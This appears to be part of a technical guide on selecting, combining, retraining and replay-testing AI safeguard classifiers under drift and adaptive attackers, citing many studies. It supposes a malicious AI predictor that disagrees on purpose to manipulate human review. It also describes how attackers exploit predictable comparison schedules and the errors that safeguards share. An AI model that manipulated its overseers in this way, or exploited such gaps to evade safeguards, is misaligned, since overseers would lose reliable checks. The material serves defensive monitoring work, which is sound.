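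In a security game, the defender commits to a randomised strategy, knowing that attackers will observe it and choose their best response. The Los Angeles airport has used this approach to schedule patrols. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one attacks can all change from round to round. Its method has expected regret of order √T, the best possible rate, even if the defender sees only the combined result of all the attacks. Some earlier methods set aside exploration rounds in each block of time, much like the operator's schedule, and had regret of order T^(2/3).

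Chen and colleagues assume that the defender and attackers know each other's payoffs, which is rarely true for a safeguard operator. Their regret measure accounts for how attackers respond within a round, but not for how today's strategy affects who attacks next month. They tested the method only in simulations.

### When different models suit different inputs

WildGuard did better than the loose version of Qwen3Guard on English prompts and worse on Arabic ones, so an operator who serves both languages can send each to the model that handles it better. This rule stays correct under one kind of drift, growth in the share of Arabic traffic. However, each language needs its own comparison. The paired test of two models 2 points apart used about 1,280 items, and a language with 100 prompts a day would take nearly two weeks to supply that many.

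Language is an obvious way to divide the traffic, but the operator may not know which other divisions matter. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection*, developed a method called CAMS that learns this from labels. It extends Model Picker, which puts weights on models, by putting weights on selection rules. A selection rule looks at an item and recommends a model. The set of rules also includes one for each model that always recommends it. CAMS handles each item as follows:

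1. Collect the models' verdicts and the rules' recommendations.
2. Add up the weight behind each recommended model and use the one with the most. If an opponent may be choosing the items, draw a rule at random instead and follow it.
3. As in Model Picker, buy a label with a probability that rises with the weighted disagreement between the verdicts.
4. If the label is bought, update the weights of the rules in the way that Model Picker updates those of the models.

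If items come independently from a fixed distribution, the regret against the best rule eventually stops growing. But for safeguard models with two verdicts and a best rule that is wrong on 5% of a million items, the main term of the proven limit on labels is about 500,000.

Liu and colleagues tested CAMS on images, gas-sensor readings, spinal medical data, and chemical compounds. On all four datasets, it had a lower total loss than always using the best single classifier. On the images, it needed less than 10% of the labels that the strongest competitor needed for the same accuracy. On the spinal data, it beat even the best single rule, although 11 of the 17 rules gave random or deliberately bad advice.

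CAMS may reduce labelling less for safeguard models. It used fewer labels than Model Picker's labelling rule on the three datasets with 3, 6 or 10 classes, but the paper does not report a reduction on the compounds dataset, the only one with two classes. With two verdicts and evenly split weights, the CAMS formula gives a 50% chance of requesting a label, compared with 25% for Model Picker. The guarantees for CAMS also compare it with the best fixed rule for choosing a model, so an outdated rule causes the same problem as an outdated model.

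Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on safeguard models in *SafeRoute*, aiming to save computing power. They paired the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with the 8-billion version. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small model had an F1 of 67.0 and the large one 70.5. A hypothetical system that used the large model only where it was right and the small one was wrong would score 81.0 and use the large model for just 5.09% of items. It would beat the large model alone because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

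SafeRoute tries to predict which items those are. Its router is a small neural network that takes the small model's internal state just before the verdict as input. To train it, Lee and colleagues labeled each training item "hard" if only the large model judged it correctly and "easy" otherwise. Few items were hard, so they had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example. In use, the small model processes every item, and the router sends the large model the ones it predicts are hard.

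SafeRoute's router captured only part of the possible gain. Across six test sets, its F1 for finding hard items averaged 49.6, versus 34.7 for a simpler method that passes items to the large model when the small model is uncertain. SafeRoute's overall safety scores were close to the large model's but well below the imaginary system's 81.0. It had less delay than the other routing methods.

Drift can also degrade routers. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which the training data did not cover, SafeRoute's F1 for finding hard items fell to 35.0, while the simpler method scored 41.7. Lee and colleagues warn that the router depends on training data that resemble the traffic. The operator also has to retrain it whenever either model changes, since an update changes which items are hard. The operator can treat the router and its two models as one candidate, audit its verdicts, and compare it with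 the single models on the usual schedule.

### Combining the models' verdicts

An operator who can run several models on every item can combine their outputs by majority vote. If three models are each wrong on 5% of items and their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 0.7%.

The operator can also give more say to models with better records. Weighted majority, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, follows the verdict with the most weight behind it and, in its simplest form, halves the weight of each model that a label proves wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. The best model's weight halves only when that model errs. If the best of K models makes E errors and the vote makes M, then (1/2)^E ≤ K × (3/4)^M, which gives

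M ≤ 2.41 × (E + log₂ K).

If the best of four models makes 500 errors on 10,000 labelled items, the vote makes at most about 1,210. This guarantee keeps the operator from following a bad model for long, but it allows the vote to do worse than the best model.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, proposed a related method that uses feedback from a human compliance team to adjust the influence of several safeguard models. Its worst-case guarantee is the usual one for prediction with expert advice. They wanted a diverse set of models, but two of the three they list are versions of Llama Guard trained on the same examples, differing in whether "needs caution" counts as unsafe. These two are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

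Mistakes that all the models share limit how far voting can reduce the error rate. Suppose three models are each wrong on 5% of items, including 3% that all of them get wrong, and their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 3.1% of items, compared with 0.7% if all their errors were independent. Adding a hundred models that get the same 3% wrong could not bring the rate below 3%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a more general version. If every pair of models has the same positive correlation in a standard statistical model of their errors, the error rate stays above a fixed limit however many models vote, even when their votes are combined in the best possible way.

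General-purpose language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

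These figures do not carry over directly to safeguard models. With only two verdicts, two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for a stack of two safeguards that blocks an item if either one flags it. If the safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the stack misses

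p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the earlier example, the two models miss 30% and 20% of type 2 attacks. A stack that runs both and blocks an item if either flags it would miss 6% if their misses were independent and about 11.5% if the correlation were 0.3. For type 1, it would miss 5% or 9.5%. All four rates are far below the 26% missed when one model is drawn at random, so an operator who can run both models on every item has little reason to choose between them at random. However, a stack gives a harmless item two chances of being blocked. In their experiments, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates from testing safeguards one at a time understated both the misses and the false refusals of the full stack.

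### Asking a person when the models disagree

The operator can also ask a person when the models disagree. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of this in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The system has several predictors. One is known to be good, but nobody knows which one, and the others may be arbitrarily bad. As each question arrives, the system compares the answers of the predictors with good records. If they agree, it uses their shared answer. If they disagree, it asks a person, uses that answer and scores every predictor against it.

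Taylor was refining a proposal in which the system searches for questions the predictors disagree on and asks a person to answer them. A malicious predictor could then disagree on purpose to get a harmful question asked. When the questions come from ordinary use, that predictor can only wait for a suitable one.

If the good predictor never errs, the system needs to ask few questions. It can discard any predictor that gives a wrong answer, and every question eliminates at least one, so four predictors lead to at most three questions. Safeguard models all make errors, so the system has to keep asking. In the earlier example of two models with accuracies of 95% and 93%, the models disagree on 6% of items and are both wrong on 3%. If people settle every disagreement correctly, the error rate falls from the better model's 5% to 3%. A service with 100,000 items a day would need 6,000 reviews a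 day, or 100 hours of work at a minute each. Each error avoided takes three reviews, so the plan is worthwhile only if a review costs less than a third as much as an error.

When the two models' errors are correlated, this plan needs less human review but removes fewer errors. If the errors were independent, people would have nearly twice as much to review, but both models would be wrong on only 0.35% of items, so the reviews would remove almost all the errors.

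Disagreements can also arise when there is no time to wait for an answer. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions are coming and ask about the disputed ones in advance, while limiting the search enough that a bad predictor could not exploit it. An agent's payment can often wait for review, but a chatbot's operator needs a default for disputed items, such as blocking them until someone has looked.

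### When every candidate has become poor

Choosing among models cannot produce a better result than the best of them. If all the candidates miss a new kind of harm in the same way, labeling the cases where they disagree will not reveal it. The operator has to find it through random audits or complaints, and then retrain a model.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard model that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, runs for its customers. One gap in the model's coverage was misinformation about territorial sovereignty. On a test set for this category, the version then in use had an F1 score of 24.62, and eight published safeguard models scored between 0 and 27.05. After retraining, Sangfor's model scored 98.98. The published models' low scores partly reflect different rules, since they were tested with their standard instructions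 and their developers may not treat this content as harmful. Still, an operator who wanted to enforce Sangfor's rules could not have done so by choosing among the models available before the retraining.

The company's system retrains its model in five steps:

1. People confirm the gap and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
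3. The system checks the examples for about three hours. It keeps all those that the current model gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
4. It trains a new model from the original base on everything kept so far, which takes about six hours on eight high-end processors.
5. It deploys the new model if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new examples. In other cases, it runs a corrective training stage of about eight hours.

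One round therefore takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. At 100,000 items a day, about 67,000 items arrive before a 16-hour round produces the new model, and 167,000 to 375,000 would arrive before the manual process did. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other one after two failed attempts. It involved a language with little available text, in which the models that write the examples are weak.

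Retraining for one threat can damage performance on others, but here the average F1 on six public test sets rose slightly over six rounds, from 85.3 to 86.8. The developers built the main test sets from their own traffic, but the gains carried over to three sets based on other researchers' published attacks, with scores between 92 and 97. Ming and colleagues also compared their system with one that retrains only when inputs look unusual. That system never retrained for two of the new categories because the harmful text looked ordinary.

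Comparing the candidates again can still help while the running model is being retrained. When requests for help with gambling became a problem, Sangfor's running version scored 59.97 on them, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a published model, scored 84.24. Retraining later raised Sangfor's score to 98.61, but switching to YuFeng-XGuard-8B would have closed much of that gap immediately. An operator with gpt-oss-safeguard among the candidates could also add the new category to that model's written policy, although the model missed many harmful items in the earlier test with new rules.

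The retrained model then joins the candidates as a challenger. It needs to be compared with the others on fresh labels, because testing it on the items it was trained on would overstate its performance.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers win in shadow running but do badly after each switch | Attackers respond to the running model | Run both models on every item, draw one at random, or compare them in long live blocks | Computing and false alarms, or lower accuracy on ordinary traffic |
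| Attacks become rare during each comparison and return afterwards | Attackers can predict the timetable | Start comparisons at random times and audit throughout | Reviewers must always be available |
| The winner differs by language, subject or product | No model is best for all inputs | Assign a model to each group, or train a router | A comparison for each group, or a router to retrain |
| Two good models often disagree, and each is right in many of those cases | The models make different errors | Have people settle the disagreements, or let several models vote | Reviews, delay and computing |
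| A vote does no better than the best model | The models share their errors | Add a model with different errors, or run the best one alone | Finding and testing another candidate |
| Random audits show that even the best candidate misses too much | A new threat or rule that no candidate handles | Switch to the least bad model, then retrain | Examples, computing and a day or more of exposure |

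## Testing a schedule before relying on it

An operator can test a schedule on past traffic before using it to choose which model runs. In a replay, the operator takes a log of old items with every candidate's verdict, steps through it in time order, and counts the errors that the schedule's choices would have caused. Testing a badly planned schedule this way wastes some labels and computing but exposes no users to harmful items.

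### Running a replay

1. Draw a random sample of items from several months of traffic. Store each item's date and text, every candidate's verdict, and the version of the model that gave it.
2. Have people label the sample, and note how long each label would have taken to arrive.
3. Split the sample by date. Use the earlier part to choose phase lengths, alarm thresholds and margins, and leave the later part untouched.
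4. Step through the later part in order. Give the schedule only the verdicts and labels that it would have had by then, and charge it for every label it uses.
5. Run the comparison plans on the same items.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with different random audits and starting days.

*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (Lee and Wong, 2026) proposes a similar replay for systems that send each request to one of several language models. The operator runs every sampled prompt on all the models, then hides most of the results, leaving every model's result visible for only 1% to 30% of items. The operator can then test several audit rates on one set of labels.

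Testing a schedule requires labels for only a small part of the log. Suppose the log covers a million items, the operator samples 2% of them, and two candidates disagree on 10% of the sample. As in the identification phase, people need to label only the disagreements, about 2,000 items, to compare any two plans that choose between those candidates. If the schedule includes audits, people must also label a random share of the agreements.

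The replay should include each candidate model only from the date the operator could first have used it. A model released in September may have been trained on jailbreaks that spread in March, so its results on the March items could overstate how well any schedule that chose it would have performed.

### Plans to compare it with

To judge the schedule's loss, the operator needs to compare it with the losses of three baselines. The first baseline chooses a model once and keeps it, which shows how much loss comes from never comparing the candidates again. The second chooses again at fixed intervals, which shows whether alarms improve on regular comparisons alone. The third uses the best candidate at every moment. No operator can do this in practice, but dynamic regret is the schedule's loss minus the loss of this baseline.

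Suppose a log has a million items, and candidates A and B start with accuracies of 95% and 90%, which they swap every 200,000 items. Each comparison uses 100 labels and always identifies the better model.

| Plan | Errors | Dynamic regret | Labels | Switches | Error rate in the worst 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate at each moment | 50,000 | 0 | – | 4 | 5% |
| Choose once | 70,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
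| Compare every 70,000 items | 55,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 4 | 7% |
| Compare every 280,000 items | 72,000 | 22,000 | 400 | 2 | 10% |

The slow clock does worse than choosing once because it runs B for 120,000 items while B is better, but then keeps running it for another 160,000 after A has recovered. A badly set clock is easy to beat, so the operator should set the clock's interval using the earlier part of the log, as with the schedule itself. If a label counts as much as one error, the faster clock adds 6,500 to the lowest possible loss. A schedule with alarms must add less than that to justify its extra parts.

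With the 2% sample, the operator could measure the 15,000-error difference between choosing once and the faster clock to within about 2,800.

### What to report

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Weighted loss | Misses and wrongly flagged items from whichever model was running, at the operator's weights |
| Dynamic regret | That loss minus the loss of the best candidate at each moment |
| Labels used | Every label bought for comparisons, audits and checks after a switch |
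| Switches | Changes of the running model, and the average loss that each one avoided |
| False alarms | Alarms raised while the incumbent's loss was steady, listed apart from real declines in which no challenger was better |
| Worst stretch | The highest loss over any run of a fixed length, such as 100,000 items |

A schedule that scores better than another on average can score worse when the two are compared on their worst stretches. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025) tested six strategies for choosing which model to run. They split a census dataset and a bank-fraud dataset into eight consecutive chunks and, after each chunk, trained a new model on all the data so far. Each strategy then chose among the available models and was scored on the last six chunks.

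One strategy always ran the newest model, and a second ran it only if it scored higher on held-back data. A third ran an A/B test, which compares the newest model with the incumbent on fresh data. The other three were bandit algorithms. Epsilon-greedy usually runs the model with the best record but sometimes picks one at random. UCB gives a bonus to models with few trials. Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for each model from its record and runs the model with the highest draw.

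| Strategy | Census, overall | Census, worst chunk | Fraud, overall | Fraud, worst chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.0545 | 0.0480 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.642 | 0.630 | 0.0690 | 0.0477 |
| UCB | 0.640 | 0.626 | 0.0529 | 0.0527 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.612 | 0.572 | 0.0548 | 0.0484 |
| Newest if it scores higher | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.0649 | 0.0560 |
| Always the newest | 0.592 | 0.528 | 0.0523 | 0.0512 |

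The census scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The fraud scores are average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a random ranking would score about 0.011. On the census data, A/B testing had the best overall score, but epsilon-greedy had the highest score on its worst chunk. On the fraud data, epsilon-greedy had the best overall score, but its score on its worst chunk was the lowest of all six.

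McClendon and colleagues conclude that well-tuned bandit methods beat the traditional ones on both datasets, although A/B testing scores highest in their census table. The fraud test is weak evidence of how well a method follows drift. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the models, and the later ones did badly on new data, so epsilon-greedy won by finding an early model and staying with it. The bandit methods earned a reward when the score rose from one batch to the next, so a model with steadily high scores earned little more than one with steadily low scores. The paper does not report what the best model for each chunk would have scored, so it is unclear how much any strategy could have improved.

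### Picking the comparison model with hindsight

The operator has to pick the model for the choose-once plan at the start of the test period. Picking the model that did best over the whole period would rely on results that no operator could have had at that point.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much this matters for safety routers, which read a request and choose the language model that will answer it. Their main dataset, from the benchmark HELM Safety, has 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained routers on some categories, tested them on others, and compared each router with a single model chosen using either the training categories or, with hindsight, the test categories. The table shows the average number of harmful answers per 100 test requests.

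| Models to choose from | Single model, picked with hindsight | Router | Single model, picked beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 22.3 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 13.9 | 16.2 |
| 44 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 11.3 |

The router always scores below the choice made with hindsight and above the choice made without it. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random instead of by category, hindsight added only 0.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 in the matching test that held out whole categories. Hindsight helps most when the test data differ from the data used to choose, which is the situation a schedule for drifting traffic is meant to handle.

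The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the test Bhatti and Vaddina set in advance. With all 44 models, the advantage of hindsight fell from 11.3 points to 1.2 when they used one of the two automated judges of harm instead of both. They also studied models that answer requests rather than classify them, and held out categories rather than later months.

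With two models to choose from, picking a better single model accounted for 98.2% of the router's average gain over the honest choice. A schedule can likewise beat the choose-once plan through a luckier first pick. Another check is therefore to start both from the same identification phase with the same labels, so that any difference must come from later switches.

Identifying the best candidate at each moment in hindsight also inflates dynamic regret. Suppose two models are equally accurate and disagree on 30 of the 500 labelled items in some week. By chance, the one that scores better that week will make about two fewer errors than the average of the two. An operator who treats it as the best candidate will measure a dynamic regret of about 0.4 percentage points per week, even though no choice could have done better.

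The operator can bound this error by randomly splitting each week's labels in half, picking the best candidate on one half, and measuring its loss on the other. This tends to understate dynamic regret because the chosen candidate may not be the true best, while picking and scoring on the same labels overstates it. The true figure lies, on average, between the two estimates.

### Shuffling away the time order

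Researchers often shuffle data before splitting it into tuning and test sets. In a shuffled version of the example log, A would be right on 93% of items and B on 92% throughout. Choosing A once would have no dynamic regret, and every later comparison would seem to waste labels.

Shuffling the log is still a useful check. If the schedule beats the choose-once plan by as much on the shuffled log as on the ordered one, its advantage does not come from following drift. Data cut into consecutive chunks may also contain no drift. McClendon and colleagues describe their data as arriving in sequence without necessarily following a pattern in time.

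The replay can also break the time order by giving the schedule its labels too early. If labels take a week to arrive and the replay supplies them immediately, the simulated operator reacts a week sooner than the real one could.

### Counting every detected change as a success

An alarm can correctly detect a change and still lead to a bad switch. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, looking at systems that detect network attacks. These systems commonly train a new model after an alarm and deploy it.

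The test streams were built from three public datasets and had 100 windows each. In most cases, the traffic changed gradually over the first 80 windows. Every plan was tested on the same streams, including one that never replaced the original model and one that always used the new model. The original model had been trained on 2,000 examples of each class.

In streams without drift, replacement models were proposed at random times, as false alarms would do. When the new models had trained on only 512 examples per class, always using them lowered balanced accuracy by 1.70, 0.65 and 0.24 points on the three datasets. With 2,000 examples per class, the average change was at most 0.19 points. In streams with drift, always using the models trained on 2,000 examples per class raised balanced accuracy by 9.44, 4.06 and 2.50 points.

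The way new models were built could even determine whether switching helped or hurt. In one version of the experiment, new models had to reuse the original model's method of scaling the data, and in another each did its own scaling. On the same streams from one dataset with drift, always switching lost 4.95 points in the first version and gained 1.03 in the second. A safeguard operator could make a similar mistake by testing a challenger with a cutoff or policy text designed for the incumbent.

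The losses also varied widely across streams. With the shared scaling, the median stream lost 2.4 points, but seven of the 30 lost more than ten. A single replay could easily miss losses that large.

When the new models had too little training data, a check with 32 labels before each switch recovered some of the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. When the new models had as much training data as the original, the check had no benefit on average. In 13 further tests on real traffic in its original order, always switching never did worse than never switching. The experiments therefore show that switching after an alarm can be harmful, but not that it usually is.

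In a replay, the operator can score each switch by comparing the old and new models' losses over a fixed number of later items. The average gain per switch is more informative than the share of switches that helped. When the new models were about as good as the old ones, roughly half the switches on two of the datasets lowered accuracy over the next five windows. But the average change was close to zero, so those switches did little harm.

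A low number of false alarms can also be misleading. A trigger based on ADWIN, a standard change detector, caused no measurable loss in the streams without drift. In those with drift, it gained only 0.71, 0.00 and 0.00 points, apparently because it rarely acted. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues ran it with eight labels per window and did not tune it, so better settings might have helped.

### Tuning on the changes used for the test

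In the example log, comparing the models every 200,000 items produces no dynamic regret, because each comparison falls on a swap. An operator who tried many intervals on this log would choose that one. If later swaps came 10,000 items after each comparison, the same schedule would leave the worse model running 95% of the time.

McClendon and colleagues set epsilon-greedy to pick a random model 10% of the time on the census data and 30% on the fraud data. The paper describes no separate data for choosing these rates, and on the census data it compares four rates on the same chunks it uses for scoring. They also made UCB's exploration setting ten times as large on the fraud data to see what would happen, which may explain why UCB did almost as badly there as always using the newest model. The rankings therefore partly reflect how well each setting suited its dataset.

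Splitting the log by date prevents most of this, but copies of the same item can still end up on both sides. In the network datasets, between 11% and 36% of the rows were exact copies of another row. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues reran their experiments on new streams, keeping all the copies of a row together in either training or testing. The benefit of training new models on more examples fell from 0.82 to 0.53 points on one dataset and from 1.00 to 0.38 on another, and hardly changed on the third. Some of the fall may be due to chance.

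Safeguard logs contain repeated prompts because people reuse jailbreaks. The operator shouldn't delete the repeats, since future traffic will also contain them. Reporting results separately for new and repeated prompts shows whether the schedule works only on attacks the operator had already seen when setting it up.

### The nearest tests of whole schedules

No one has published a test of a whole schedule on safeguard models, so the closest evidence comes from other systems. In *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) built a bandit that repeatedly tries to pick the fairest, rather than the most accurate, of five models that estimate bail for people awaiting trial. To test a model on a case, the bandit varies the person's gender and race and counts a success if the predicted bail stays nearly the same.

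The bandit uses Thompson sampling to choose which model to test on each case. A window of cases ends once a simulation gives a 95% probability that further testing could improve the choice by no more than about 1%. The winner then runs during the next window while testing continues. Part of each model's record carries over. With a memory of 10%, a model with 110 successes and 2 failures begins the next window with 11 successes and 1 failure, since 10% of 2 failures is 0.2 and the minimum count is 1.

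A longer memory made the choice of model more stable. Over ten experiments, the running model changed an average of 34 times with a memory of 5%, 20 times with 10%, and 16 times with 25%. Anisetti and colleagues also measured how much the choices differed from those of a version without memory, and this error score rose by 49% from the shortest memory to the longest. But the version without memory starts over in every window and may switch models by chance, so a different choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

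The bandit can also replace a model before the window ends if its results fall too far behind. Anisetti and colleagues count 89% of these early replacements as correct because the ranking at the end of the window also supported a change. This shows that the early replacements usually agreed with the method's own later ranking, which is weaker evidence than an independent check that the new model was fairer. They also used hindsight when they dropped one of the five models because it never came first on samples from the same ten experiments.

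Lee and Wong compared their schedule with the best possible choices, but on artificial data. They simulated 4,800 requests and four kinds of language model with shared limits on computing and delay. The mix of tasks and the quality of the models changed after 1,600 requests and again after 3,200. A random 28% of requests, and all of the first 400, revealed noisy results for every model. The routers used these audits to predict which model would suit each request.

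| What the router learned from | Total utility | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of current quality | 3,522.0 | 0 |
| Audits among the latest 700 requests | 3,437.5 | 84.5 |
| All audits so far | 3,436.6 | 85.4 |
| Audits among the first 400 requests only | 3,411.7 | 110.3 |

Lee and Wong say the updating router kept 97% to 98% of the best possible utility. The router that never updated kept 96.9%, so the two look similar on this measure. But updating reduced the shortfall from the best possible utility, which corresponds to dynamic regret, by about 23%.

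The router with a 700-request window beat the one with the full history by only 0.9, well within the margin of error. On this stream, collecting new audits mattered much more than discarding old ones. Lee and Wong found that a broad range of intermediate window lengths did well, but they warn against treating that range as a general recommendation.

The reported utility also does not subtract the cost of the audits. After the first 400 requests, updating required about 1,230 audits and added 25.8 units of utility, where a perfect answer is worth 1. That is about 0.02 units per audit, so updating was worthwhile only if an audit cost less than about a fiftieth of the value of a perfect answer. Human labels for a safeguard model could easily cost more than that.

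An operator can reuse these studies' designs more safely than their settings. Running every plan on the same stream and keeping old models as candidates should work equally well for safeguards. A longer memory should reduce switching but slow the response to change, because old results carry more weight. Whether a 10% memory, a 700-request window or a 30% exploration rate suits an operator's system depends on the speed of drift, the gap between models and the amount of noise. Anisetti and colleagues could test fairness without human labels, and none of the three studies had attackers who responded to the choice of model.

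### Testing changes that the log lacks

A replay can test a schedule only on the changes recorded in the log. If the log contains four swaps, the replay tests the schedule's response to a swap only four times, however many items the operator samples from those months. The operator can add artificial changes to test other cases. Lee and Wong suggest updating one model or shifting the mix of tasks while keeping everything else the same. For safeguard models, the operator could raise the share of Arabic prompts from 5% to 40% over a simulated month, or replace one candidate's verdicts with those of its next version from a chosen date.

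The operator knows when each artificial change happened and which candidate it favoured, so they can easily measure how long the schedule took to respond and check whether it switched to the right model. These results should stay separate from those on natural drift, since the operator chose the size and speed of the changes. The test should also include some changes that make every candidate worse by the same amount. In those cases, a good schedule should raise an alarm, compare the models and keep the incumbent.

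Neither kind of replay shows how attackers would react to a switch, because the items in the log are fixed. After the replay, the operator can run the schedule on live traffic for a few weeks without following its recommendations, recording each one before the results are known. This tests whether labels arrive on time and whether the alarms work on current traffic. To learn how attackers respond, the operator still needs live blocks long enough for them to react.
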